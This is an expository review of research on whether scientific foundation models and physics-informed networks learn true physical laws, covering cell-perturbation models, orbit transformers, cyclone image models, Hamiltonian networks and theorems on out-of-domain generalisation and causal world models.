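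AiSeek's *Illumina's BioInsight AI Lab wins the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) reports, from the company's announcement, that Illumina's model used the company's Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 disease-relevant cell lines. The rules allowed any training data, so the test lines were unseen only in the sense that the organisers had released no perturbation results for them. With such a large atlas, Illumina may well have measured similar cells. The result is good evidence that collecting more interventions improves predictions for new cell lines, but weaker evidence that a network can work out from a cell's unaltered state how its regulation differs from that of other cells.

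### Comparing a model with a known network

A model may predict accurately without having learned which genes regulate which, and the regulatory links in real cells aren't known completely enough to check this. In November 2026, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore simulated cells from an invented network of 128 genes, each with ten regulators, some activating and some repressing. They rewired half the links in a second version of the network to represent another type of cell.

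Expression in the simulation follows

dx = (A x + b + γ) dt + noise.

The vector x holds each gene's expression level, the matrix A holds the regulatory links between genes, b sets the baseline, and γ is zero except at the perturbed gene. Once the cells reach a steady state, the average change in expression is −A⁻¹γ, which includes all indirect effects. The product Aγ gives the direct effects on other genes.

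The example from the start of this section shows why the two differ. Suppose all three genes decay at rate 1, A activates B with strength 0.5 and B represses C with strength 0.5. A perturbation of γ = −4 on gene A changes A by −4, B by −2 and C by +1. B and C both respond, but only B is a direct target. Anyone recovering the network from these responses has to work out that A affects C only through B.

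The researchers pretrained scGPT on 8 million simulated control cells, attached STATE's decoder, and fine-tuned the combined model on 5 million more control cells and 1 million perturbed ones. All 128 perturbations appeared in training, so the model was tested on new cells but not on new perturbations. It told the perturbations apart very well, with a centroid accuracy of 0.96. On the 20 genes that changed most, its error was 1.12, compared with 1.26 when the average perturbed cell was used as the prediction. Over all genes, the model did worse than this baseline, with an error of 0.86 compared with 0.61.

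They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through a network and divides credit for it among the inputs. One attribution measured how much the input naming the perturbed gene contributed to each predicted expression value, and the other measured how much that gene's expression in the control cells contributed. They compared the true links with both attributions, the expression changes in the simulated data and the changes the model predicted.

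| Compared with the true network | Direct links | Activating or repressing | Total effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression changes in the data | Closest match | Closest match | Closest match |
| Changes predicted by the model | Much weaker | Much weaker | Much weaker |
| Credit to the perturbation input | About as good as the predicted changes | About as good | Slightly better |
| Credit to the perturbed gene's expression | Modest match | No match | No match |

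The attributions only partly matched the true network, and looking inside the model revealed little about regulation beyond what its predictions already showed. However, the credit given to the perturbed gene's expression recovered direct links better than chance. None of 999 randomly rewired networks, which kept the number of links into and out of each gene the same, matched the attributions as well as the true network did.

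The results were weaker in a more realistic test. Biologists usually know only a few of the links, so the researchers kept only those between each perturbed gene and the six genes that responded to it most strongly. The attributions recovered these links better than randomly chosen targets, but not significantly better than rewired networks. They identified the genes that respond, B and C in the example, but did not distinguish the direct target from the indirect one.

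The conditions were also favourable, with 8,192 simulated cells for each perturbation, linear equations and no unseen genes. Real regulation is more complicated, and real data are noisier. The attributions were more useful for judging predictions than for mapping the network. Predictions tended to be more accurate when the perturbation input received a larger share of the attribution, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was still 0.67 after accounting for the size and spread of the predicted changes.

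## Tests of whether accurate models have learned the law

A gene model told perturbations apart almost perfectly, but tracing its predictions back through the network recovered only some of the true regulatory links. Similarly, fine-tuned Poseidon's predictions had low errors but fitted the governing equation poorly. An accurate forecast shows that a model has a rule that works under the test conditions, but more than one rule may work there.

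Planetary orbits are the classic example. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to forecast a planet's path. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a lone planet, both descriptions give the same forecast. Now suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1 and the star's mass suddenly doubles. Under Newton's law, the planet falls to a distance of 1/3 and swings back out, whereas continuing the old curve would leave it on the circle. Accurate forecasts of undisturbed orbits are therefore compatible with either rule.

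### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its input was each body's position at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

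To find out which rule lay behind these forecasts, they looked at the model's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule a learner favours when its data allow several. Many curves pass through two points, for example, and a method that always draws a straight line has a bias towards lines. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from a few examples according to a system's Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe works as follows:

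1. Invent a quantity by taking a random weighted sum of the numbers in the Newtonian state, and calculate it for 100 points on different orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on those 100 labelled points.
3. Use the copy to predict the quantity at new points.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. Check whether points with similar states get similar predictions, and points with different states get different ones.

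The test compares the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as input. The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself, giving it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the force vectors poorly. The oracle, which averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states, predicted them well.

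For a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer on force strengths from about 10,000 systems. A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the mass can't be inferred from positions alone. They therefore included two true force values from every test system, so the model only had to work out how force depends on distance. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to five samples of the predictions.

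| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions found the true law in all five samples. The odd formulas don't show that the transformer had learned those laws, because a formula search tends to return odd formulas when no simple one fits. The disagreement between samples is stronger evidence that the transformer didn't apply one law everywhere, because a model that did should have given similar formulas.

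An easier version used pairs of bodies with similar masses. It produced a force proportional to m₁ exp(−r), which weakens with distance, as it should, but far too quickly. Between r = 1 and r = 10 it falls by a factor of about 8,000, while the true force falls by a factor of 100.

General language models also made mostly poor predictions. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times in each of five solar systems, with the force strength at ten of those times, and asked for the force strength at the others. The formulas fitted to their predictions were still simpler than the orbit transformer's. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the test measured whether they would recognise the law from ten values. The test was also small, and all three models are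 now well behind the best available.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can forecast well but extrapolate poorly. A network trained on sequences of moves and then fine-tuned to output the board often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The network had kept as much of the state as its training task needed. Across five network designs, those with better probe scores also did better when fine-tuned on new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. The correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, depending on the question and the measure.

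### Cyclones that look alike

A network that works from images has to infer the physical state before it can apply any law to that state. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision foundation models infer the physical state of tropical cyclones. Researchers increasingly apply these models, which are pretrained on general images or videos, to satellite pictures.

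Their benchmark, TC-Bench, matches infrared satellite images from 1980 to 2024 with records of each storm's central pressure and strongest wind. After cleaning, it covers 2,601 cyclones. The team kept each pretrained model frozen and trained only a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that estimates a physical quantity. They ran three tests:

- **Static fidelity:** whether the probe can estimate central pressure from one image.
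- **Dynamic coherence:** whether the same probe, applied to images three hours apart, gives the right change in pressure.
- **Manifold consistency:** whether separate estimates of pressure and wind fit together. At equal central pressure, storms near the equator should have stronger winds, because the effect of the Earth's rotation is weaker there.

The third test relies on the same balance of forces that FourCastNet's forecasts broke near the centres of cyclones.

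The six families of image models included DINOv3, CLIP and MAE. Probes trained on storms from all but one weather agency also worked on the agency left out, so the models seemed robust by the usual standard. But all three tests gave worse results for intense storms (pressure below 980 hectopascals). The error in the wind speed gap between low and high latitudes rose from about 20% to about 55%. The true gap among intense storms is about 15 knots, so an error of that size could leave a predicted gap of only about 7 knots.

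Yao and colleagues use the term "perception-physics paradox" for the case where a model handles unfamiliar images and predicts a physical quantity well on average, yet loses the differences between physical states that a scientist needs. Two storms with pressures of 905 and 915 hectopascals both have a clear eye and similar clouds, so a network trained on appearance represents them almost identically. In DINOv3, the number of directions in which the representations varied substantially fell by about 60% among intense storms. The opposite error can also occur, as in one example where the clouds spread while the pressure stayed the same, but the estimated pressure changed by more than 30 hectopascals.

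The team also tested more flexible probes and models trained on video. In the table, an error of 1 is roughly the error from always guessing the average pressure.

| Model | Error, moderate storms | Error, intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small neural network as probe | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| DINOv3, small transformer as probe | 0.284 | 0.503 |
| VideoMAE | 0.333 | 0.434 |
| X-CLIP | 0.251 | 0.353 |
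| V-JEPA 2 | 0.235 | 0.334 |
| Ordinary image network trained from scratch | Not reported | 0.4 |

Error rose for intense storms in every pretrained model, so neither weak probes nor still images fully explain the problem. Some of the rise must come from the task, because intense storms are harder to tell apart. Yao and colleagues argue that the images still contain the information, since a network trained from scratch on cyclone images had a lower error than the frozen image models. But X-CLIP and V-JEPA 2 had lower errors than that network, perhaps because they see several frames. The evidence that pretrained models lose the information is therefore good for models trained on still images and weaker for video models. None of these networks had been trained to forecast storms, so the results don't show whether a weather model would have the same weakness.

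### Can fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

The TC-Bench team froze their models, whereas the orbit probe retrains the whole network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining can erase the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning drastically changed the network's deeper layers. It reduced the training error by discarding speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and relying on mass, which stays constant. The formulas from the original experiment fit this account, since three of the five contain a mass and no distance.

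Internò and colleagues instead froze the network and trained a linear probe to predict the force at the next time step. They tested it on conditions outside the pretraining range, such as different stellar masses or a different gravitational constant. The probe recovered the inverse-square pattern, and its best correlations with the true values exceeded 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

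They used the same method on networks trained to forecast fluids. For a turbulent layer of gas, the probe's estimate of internal energy matched the formula 1.48 × pressure, close to the true coefficient of 1.5. This is less impressive because pressure is one of the network's inputs. A linear regression on the raw inputs did much worse, but it had a separate weight for every grid point, while the probe used the same weights everywhere. With shared weights, the raw pressure alone would have given nearly the right answer.

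The supernova simulation is stronger evidence against using fine-tuning to test what a network learned in pretraining. The networks forecast the simulation poorly and the frozen probe found little, but after full fine-tuning the energy estimates were off by only 18% on average, with a very wide spread. Fine-tuning can therefore also supply knowledge that pretraining did not. On the turbulent layer, fine-tuning made little difference, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.83 for the frozen probe.

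Vafa and colleagues had already given two reasons for fine-tuning. A probe of a frozen network may recover many quantities from its internal numbers, but it can't show which of them the network uses. People also mostly use foundation models by adapting them, so behaviour after adaptation is what matters in practice. The team varied the amount of fine-tuning only for Othello. As the transformer's fine-tuning examples increased from 10 to 500, its score for separating different boards rose from 0.36 to 0.85, but its score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.86 to 0.58, and no setting made both scores high.

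These replies justify using the probe to test how useful a pretrained model is for a new task, but they don't show that the orbit transformer contained nothing like Newton's law, because the frozen probe found something like it. If a model does represent the force and full fine-tuning destroys that representation, a laboratory adapting the model may do better to train only a small readout.

### Ellipses instead of forces

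A model may also fail a test for Newtonian forces because it uses Kepler's ellipses. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in transformers trained on simulated orbits.

Liu and colleagues first identified a problem with the original setup. Rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins turns positions into unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the released orbit transformer, a linear probe recovered a coordinate from its symbol with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Errors of that size make it hard to calculate the distances that the inverse-square law depends on. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added some noise in training to keep rollouts stable.

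They then varied how many past positions the network received. With 100, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two, the pattern reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. This makes sense, because for short time steps the next position follows from the last two:

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + (acceleration) × Δt².

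An accurate forecast from two positions requires the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a hundred positions, the network can instead fit a curve and continue it. The curve-fitting version also made better long forecasts, because a long stretch of orbit averages out noise.

The ellipse is a correct description, but a test that looks only for forces would mark it as a failure. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the analyst to name the candidate law beforehand. Ellipses only work for undisturbed orbits, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the force-based version would extrapolate better, but they did not test this. Every star they simulated had the same mass, so their networks never had to learn how force depends on stellar mass.

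In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues kept the rounded coordinates and changed other parts of the design. They trained one version of the transformer on positions relative to the star, with an added objective that links each body's movement to the change in its internal representation. They then fine-tuned on 25 force values per orbit and measured how well the predicted force arrows lined up with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement.

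| Model | Familiar orbits | More elongated orbits | Star's mass doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| Relative positions and added objective | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.413 |

The gain persisted under both changes without refitting, but the better model was still far from Newton's law. The true arrow always points at the star, whatever its mass, so a model with the right rule would have scored 1 in every column. The results also come from a single pretraining run, but they show that the way data is presented affects what a network learns, even when the underlying orbits are the same.

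### Decoding, use and extrapolation

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate findings as one. A simple probe may be able to decode a quantity from the network's internal numbers, the network may use that quantity to produce its output, and its predictions may follow the law under new conditions.

The easiest thing to show is that a physical quantity can be decoded from a model's activations. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that probes can recover gravity and launch angle from inside video generators. These probes scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher than similar probes on the generators' inputs, so they weren't just reading the information from the input. But a probe can succeed through a coincidence in its training data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to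 locate the target object. If the target was always a red mug in training, the probe may only have learned to find red mugs.

Testing whether a network uses a quantity requires changing that quantity inside the network and observing the output. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) does this for conserved quantities. For example, a pendulum swinging to 40° has almost four times the energy of one swinging to 20°, and can serve as its "donor". The method finds the direction that encodes energy in the network's state for the first pendulum, replaces the value there with the donor's, and runs the rest of the network for one step. If the output shifts in line with the donor's energy, the network uses energy.

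They measured this as a correlation, where 0 means the swap has no systematic effect and 1 means the output follows the donor. For comparison, they trained a new output layer on the same frozen network to predict the conserved quantity or something that depends on it, such as how far the pendulum will swing.

| System | Quantity | Decoding, R² | Effect of swap on forecast | Effect on new output layer |
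|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Orbit under an inverse-square force | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon, middle of the network | Kinetic energy and total velocity | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Every quantity could be decoded, but none affected the forecast. A pendulum's angle and angular velocity fully determine its next state, so a model that tracks them can forecast it without using energy. The same reasoning supports a common defence of surrogates, that a model can forecast usefully without containing the law in the form a physicist would write it. If an engineer only wants the next state of a familiar system, it doesn't matter that the network ignores energy.

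The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than the high values, because a network may store energy in several places and the swap changes only one of them. Liao and Cao note that this makes their positive results conservative, but it also means some of the zeros could be false negatives.

Whether a network uses the right quantity matters more when conditions change. Liao and Cao compared models that all decoded the relevant quantity perfectly, yet their accuracy outside the training range differed by up to a factor of 7.2. Decoding scores therefore could not predict the differences. The gap between the swap's effect on the new output layer and its effect on the forecast predicted them with a correlation of 0.97.

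Even a probe that works outside the training range, like the frozen probe for orbits, shows only that the quantity can still be decoded there. Changing the system and checking the forecast tests extrapolation directly, as Wang, Wei and colleagues did when they reversed the sign of gravity. This test does not require access to the network's internals, so it applies whether the model uses forces, ellipses or something nobody has thought to look for.

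## Which built-in structure gives which kind of generalisation

The reversed-gravity test comes from a September 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues tested which piece of built-in physics produces which benefit. A new design that outperforms an old one usually differs from it in several ways, so the team changed one ingredient at a time. They used simulations of three bodies that attract one another and models of roughly the same size, about 139,000 parameters. They trained the models to predict a single time step, then ran them for 2,000 steps, a hundred times the training horizon.

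### A learned energy and a symplectic step

A Hamiltonian network takes positions q and momenta p (mass times velocity) and outputs one number, the energy H. Fixed equations turn this energy into motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

H then stays constant along any exact solution, because the two contributions to its change cancel:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

Models of atoms use the same idea when they derive all forces from a single energy.

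A computer has to move in finite steps, which can undo this. For a spring with H = ½(q² + p²), the forward Euler method computes both new values from the old ones and multiplies the energy by 1 + h² at every step of length h. With h = 0.1, the energy after 2,000 steps is more than 400 million times its starting value. A symplectic step updates the momentum first and uses the new momentum to move the position:

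p′ = p − hq,  q′ = q + hp′.

These two updates exactly conserve q² + p² − hqp, so the energy stays within about 5% of a fixed value however long the run. Wang and colleagues used leapfrog, a more accurate symplectic step. Symplectic steps in general almost exactly conserve a slightly altered version of the energy for a very long time. But the energy here is the one the network learned, so the true energy can still drift if the two differ.

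The table gives the median run's drift, which is the change in true energy divided by its starting value. The penalties in the second and third rows use the exact formula for the true energy. The neural ODE has no energy function.

| Model | Drift, 100 steps | Drift, 500 steps | Drift, 2,000 steps | Runs that broke down, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured network | 2.6 | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | 61 |
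| Weak energy penalty | 3.3 | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | 123 |
| Strong energy penalty | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Hamiltonian network, symplectic step | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

Only the Hamiltonian network stayed bounded in the long runs, because of its built-in conservation, but its energy still changed by about seven times the starting value. Its squared error in the predicted state was 10 to 14 times the natural variation, much worse than always predicting the average. At 100 steps, the neural ODE had drifted a fifth as much as the Hamiltonian network and the strongly penalised network less than a thirtieth as much, so either would be better for a short forecast.

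### A force proportional to G

The second ingredient concerns how the strength of gravity, G, enters the model. Every model received G as an input, and in training it was always positive. An ordinary Hamiltonian network learns a potential energy V(q, G) in which G can have any effect whatsoever. The factored version learns a function U of the positions alone and multiplies it by G:

V(q, G) = G U(q).

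The force on body i is then

Fᵢ(q, G) = −∂V/∂qᵢ = −G ∂U/∂qᵢ.

Replacing G with −G changes the force to +G ∂U/∂qᵢ, which is −Fᵢ(q, G). As long as G doesn't also affect the kinetic energy, every pull becomes an equally strong push, whatever U the network has learned. The sign reversal is therefore built in by the designer, and the network learns only the shape of U from the data.

That shape can still be wrong in regions the new motion reaches. Suppose a factored model of a pendulum was trained on swings of up to 40°. Under reversed gravity, it correctly predicts a force pushing the bob away from the bottom, but the bob soon passes 40°, where the training data did not constrain U.

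Wang and colleagues tested three negative values of G. They counted a forecast as following the new law if its path was closer to the true repulsive path than to the attractive one. The factored Hamiltonian network passed at all three values, with errors of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 equals the natural variation. The unfactored network failed at all three, with an error of about 2.7.

They then combined the two ingredients:

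| Model | Energy conserved | G factored | Drift, 2,000 steps | Followed repulsion | Error under repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured network | No | No | Over 10,000 | No | Not given |
| Hamiltonian network | Yes | No | 3.9 | No | About 2.7 |
| Factored graph network | No | Yes | Over 10,000 | Yes | 0.35 |
| Factored Hamiltonian network | Yes | Yes | 1.7 | Yes | 0.08 |

The Hamiltonian network's drift is 3.9 here and 7.1 in the earlier comparison, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The third row is the weakest evidence, because comparing a path with two references means little once the path has diverged. According to the study's appendix, the graph network's "yes" is only descriptive until someone checks the network's short-horizon accuracy.

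Better evidence that factoring works without conservation comes from a separate experiment on coupled oscillators, with twelve repeats. It tested every combination of energy-based or unrestricted models, factored or unfactored couplings, and three kinds of integrator. At a coupling of the opposite sign to those in training, the error was about 0.0035 with factoring and 0.985 without it. This contrast somewhat overstates the benefit of factoring, because the unfactored models received the coupling through features centred on positive values, which carry little information about negative ones. A flexible network that took the coupling as a plain number had an error of about 0.07, which is about twenty times the factored error but far below 0.985.

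Several controls tested whether more data or a larger model would have been enough. Increasing the training set from 32 to 512 trajectories raised the unfactored Hamiltonian network's error under repulsion from 0.76 to 2.67, because more examples of attraction taught it to keep predicting attraction. An unstructured network trained on both signs of G learned repulsion, but its long runs still diverged. The factored model, trained on three bodies, still predicted repulsion with 32 bodies, though its energy drift rose from 0.2 to 102.

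When a flexible pathway was added alongside the factored one, it took over 42% of the force, and the error under repulsion rose to 0.43. A penalty on the flexible pathway reduced its share to almost nothing and the error to 0.09. Hybrid designs therefore risk losing the benefit of built-in physics if the flexible network is free to learn that physics itself.

### When the assumption is wrong

Friction removes energy, so a model that conserves energy can't represent it. Under two strengths of drag, the true system lost energy at rates of 0.033 and 0.091, while the conserving models lost almost none. Adding a separate friction term made the models lose energy, but too slowly, at rates of 0.014 and 0.063.

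Factoring can also fail in a way that the training error doesn't reveal. The heat that a current generates in a wire grows with the square of the current, so a reversed current still heats the wire. Over a narrow range of positive currents, a straight line fits the heating well, but a model that assumes proportionality would predict cooling when the current is reversed. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with a force that depends on G². A model linear in G fitted the training range nearly as well as the correct one, with an error of 0.014 against 0.010. At negative G, it wrongly reversed the force and had an error of 0.343, against 0.022 for the correct model.

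Tests at positive values of G identified the correct form among several candidates only half the time, while a single test at G = −1 always did. Where such a test is possible, it is a much stronger check on the assumed form than more data from the familiar range.

A built-in guarantee can also stop a model from representing the change a researcher wants to study. For particles in a heat bath, the team built a model in which friction could only remove energy and the random kicks from the bath matched that friction. The model's temperature was within about 19% of the true value, but it couldn't represent negative friction, which adds energy. A version with friction proportional to a signed coefficient could represent negative friction, but its temperature error was 97%.

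### Why data from one region can't settle another

These experiments leave open whether a good enough learner could do without the assumptions. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove that data alone can't guarantee out-of-domain generalisation for systems with several long-run behaviours. One such system is a ball that rolls with friction over a track with two dips and ends up in the left or right dip depending on where it starts. The starting states that lead to one dip form that dip's basin of attraction.

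The theorem assumes that all the recordings come from the left basin, that the learner may choose any smooth law of motion dx/dt = f(x), and that no single path in the unseen right basin passes close to every point there. The last assumption holds for a ball that comes to rest. Infinitely many laws then fit the left basin perfectly but are wrong by at least some fixed amount in the right one.

The proof constructs them. Choose a small patch of the right basin, away from the dip itself, and a smooth function Λ that equals 1 in the middle of the patch and 0 everywhere outside it. Let s be a law under which the ball comes to rest at a point in the middle of the patch. Then define

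g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x) [s(x) − f(x)].

In the left basin Λ is 0, so g and f are identical and no recording from there can distinguish them. In the patch g equals s, and a ball released there stops on a slope where no real ball would. Moving the false resting point gives infinitely many such laws. Neither more recordings from the left basin nor a different loss function helps distinguish them from f.

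This construction resembles Ananth and Yue's false energy wells in models of atoms. In both cases, the proof establishes that wrong answers exist but not how often training produces them. Göring and colleagues therefore ran experiments on the Duffing oscillator, a standard two-basin system. They trained three widely used kinds of model 50 times each on one basin, and the models reproduced it but failed on the other. They also took networks that had already learned both basins and retrained them on one. This raised the error in the other basin about twentyfold, while the error in the retrained basin stayed roughly the same.

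A second theorem covers the opposite case, where the researcher knows which terms the law may contain. The law is then a sum of known functions with unknown weights, dx/dt = θ₁ψ₁(x) + θ₂ψ₂(x) + …. If two different sets of weights both reproduce a recorded path, their difference is a set of weights, not all zero, that makes the sum zero everywhere along that path. If no such set exists, the weights are unique, and a single path from one basin determines the motion in all of them.

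Data from a circular orbit x² + y² = 1 cannot determine the law uniquely, because adding a multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the law does not change the fit. Similarly, observations of a planet on a perfectly circular orbit give the force at only one distance. The list of terms must also be right. When Göring and colleagues left out the cubic term of the Duffing equation, the method failed outside the region covered by its training data.

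A symmetry can also rule out false laws. If the two dips are mirror images, a reflection-equivariant network that is accurate on the left dip must also be accurate on the right one. But if they aren't mirror images, a network that is accurate on the left dip will predict the wrong shape for the right one.

*Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) reports generalisation to unseen states with reservoir computing, which trains only the output layer of a fixed random network. This is compatible with the theorem, because a learner can happen to favour the right law, even though we can't confirm from the data that it has.

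### Extrapolating past a tipping point

Daniel Durstewitz's group, which proved these theorems, has since found assumptions weaker than a full list of terms. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study systems in which a control parameter p, such as the strength of heating under a fluid, enters as

dx/dt = f₀(x) + p f₁(x).

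This is the factored coupling plus a part that doesn't depend on p. The networks learn from recordings at many values of p, with a hidden feature that varies between recordings. The researchers then fit a formula to how the feature changes with p and extend it beyond the training range.

They found three reasons why earlier networks of this type broke down. They could not remove one, which affects networks that jump from one state to the next, because a parameter with a linear effect on the rate of change has a nonlinear effect on the new state. They found remedies for the other two. In most physical systems the parameter affects only one or two mechanisms, but the hidden feature could influence every weight. This created small false effects that did little harm in training but grew in proportion to the distance outside the training range. Penalising all but a few of these effects suppressed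 them.

The remaining problem is that using one hidden feature to set several constants can limit how far a system's resting point moves. For example, the equation dx/dt = −kx + c has a resting point at x = c/k. If one hidden feature z sets both constants, with k = k₀ + az and c = c₀ + bz, the resting point approaches b/a as z grows. In the Lorenz system, a small model of convection, the resting points keep moving outwards as the heating increases. Trede and colleagues solved this with two separate features, one for the terms that shift the resting point and one for the terms that set how fast nearby states approach or separate.

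With the first remedy, networks trained on Lorenz systems that settle down also predicted the onset of chaos at stronger heating, where the ordinary network failed. With the second, networks trained on the resting state of a chemical oscillator predicted both the start of oscillation and its later end. Giving the ordinary network two unrestricted features didn't have the same effect. The tests cover small systems and depend on the parameter entering in the assumed form, so the heating-wire problem applies too.

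### Why robustness to many shifts requires a causal model

The work on extrapolation studies what a learner must assume. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead prove that any agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, regardless of its architecture or training.

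Their argument recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 3 points more than not carrying one on a rainy day, and 1 point less on a dry day. Someone sets the air pressure low, and rain follows with an unknown probability r. The umbrella's expected advantage is 3r − (1 − r) = 4r − 1. Now suppose an experimenter sets the pressure low with probability q and otherwise forces the day to stay dry. The advantage becomes

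q(4r − 1) − (1 − q) = 4qr − 1.

An optimal agent that knows q, but not which intervention took place, starts carrying the umbrella once q exceeds 1/(4r). If it switches at q = 0.5, then r = 0.5. The switching point therefore gives the probability of rain when someone sets the pressure, which is a causal quantity. (If r were below a quarter, the experimenter would mix in forced rain instead.) Getting a different probability at high pressure would show that pressure affects rain. Setting a barometer's needle would not change the probability.

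The full proof applies this trick to one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and works backwards from the variables that determine the payoff. It needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't influence the environment variables that matter for the payoff. Forecasting qualifies, since predicting the weather doesn't change it, but steering a robot doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single choice is always right.
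- The agent does well under every mixture of interventions that reset or remap individual variables, including variables it can't observe.

The result then holds for almost all such tasks, except for finely tuned coincidences. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, the recovered model is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under these shifts.

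The third assumption is by far the most demanding. The factored gravity network still worked when G was reversed, but it had no advantage over the other models when the masses changed, so success on one kind of shift is very little evidence of success on others. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. When the training data don't identify one, no agent can learn it or be robust in this sense.

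Later work has relaxed the first assumption. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a result for tasks in which the decision affects the environment. Its own method treats shifts as interventions and lets an agent plan while uncertain about which shift has occurred. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. The exception is an optimal agent concerned only with the immediate outcome, which needn't learn how its actions change the environment.

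A model may also learn causal structure without being given a causal graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal graph on matched data. The graph did not change out-of-distribution error when the models could observe the whole environment. It helped when they could observe only part of it, by limiting the spread of errors, and when the layout changed. This fits the theorem, which concerns what an agent has learned, however its designers built it.

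### From three bodies to large pretrained models

Small systems allow tests that are impractical on foundation models, because the true law is known and a researcher can retrain dozens of versions, changing one thing at a time. But the model in Wang and colleagues' study received the exact value of G and, in the main tests, the exact positions and momenta. All the data came from simulations.

The largest difference is probably the breadth of the pretraining data. A network trained only on gravity has no examples of repulsion to learn from, whereas one pretrained on thousands of systems may have examples of like charges repelling. The large study's pretraining data could therefore already cover a law that counts as changed in the small study, just as training on both signs of G taught an unstructured network to handle both. Broad pretraining can also act as an assumption in Göring and colleagues'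 sense, since a model pretrained on many two-dip systems might reasonably predict a second dip in a new one. Their theorem holds for a network of any size, but it concerns what recordings of one system can determine, so it doesn't rule out help from other systems. How reliable that help is depends on whether the new system resembles them.

The study's evidence on scale is limited. Wang and colleagues attached small trained components to V-JEPA 2, a video model, and the error under reversed gravity hardly changed between the versions with 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Factored components did better than unfactored ones at the same task. Because the video model stayed frozen, the experiment tests whether a larger model represents the motion more usefully. It doesn't show how a billion-parameter network trained on simulations would extrapolate.

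Energy conservation is already built into models of atoms, with the same benefit and the same limit as in the three-body study. It suits fluids less well, and conserving mass is safer there, because viscosity turns motion into heat that most fluid models don't track.

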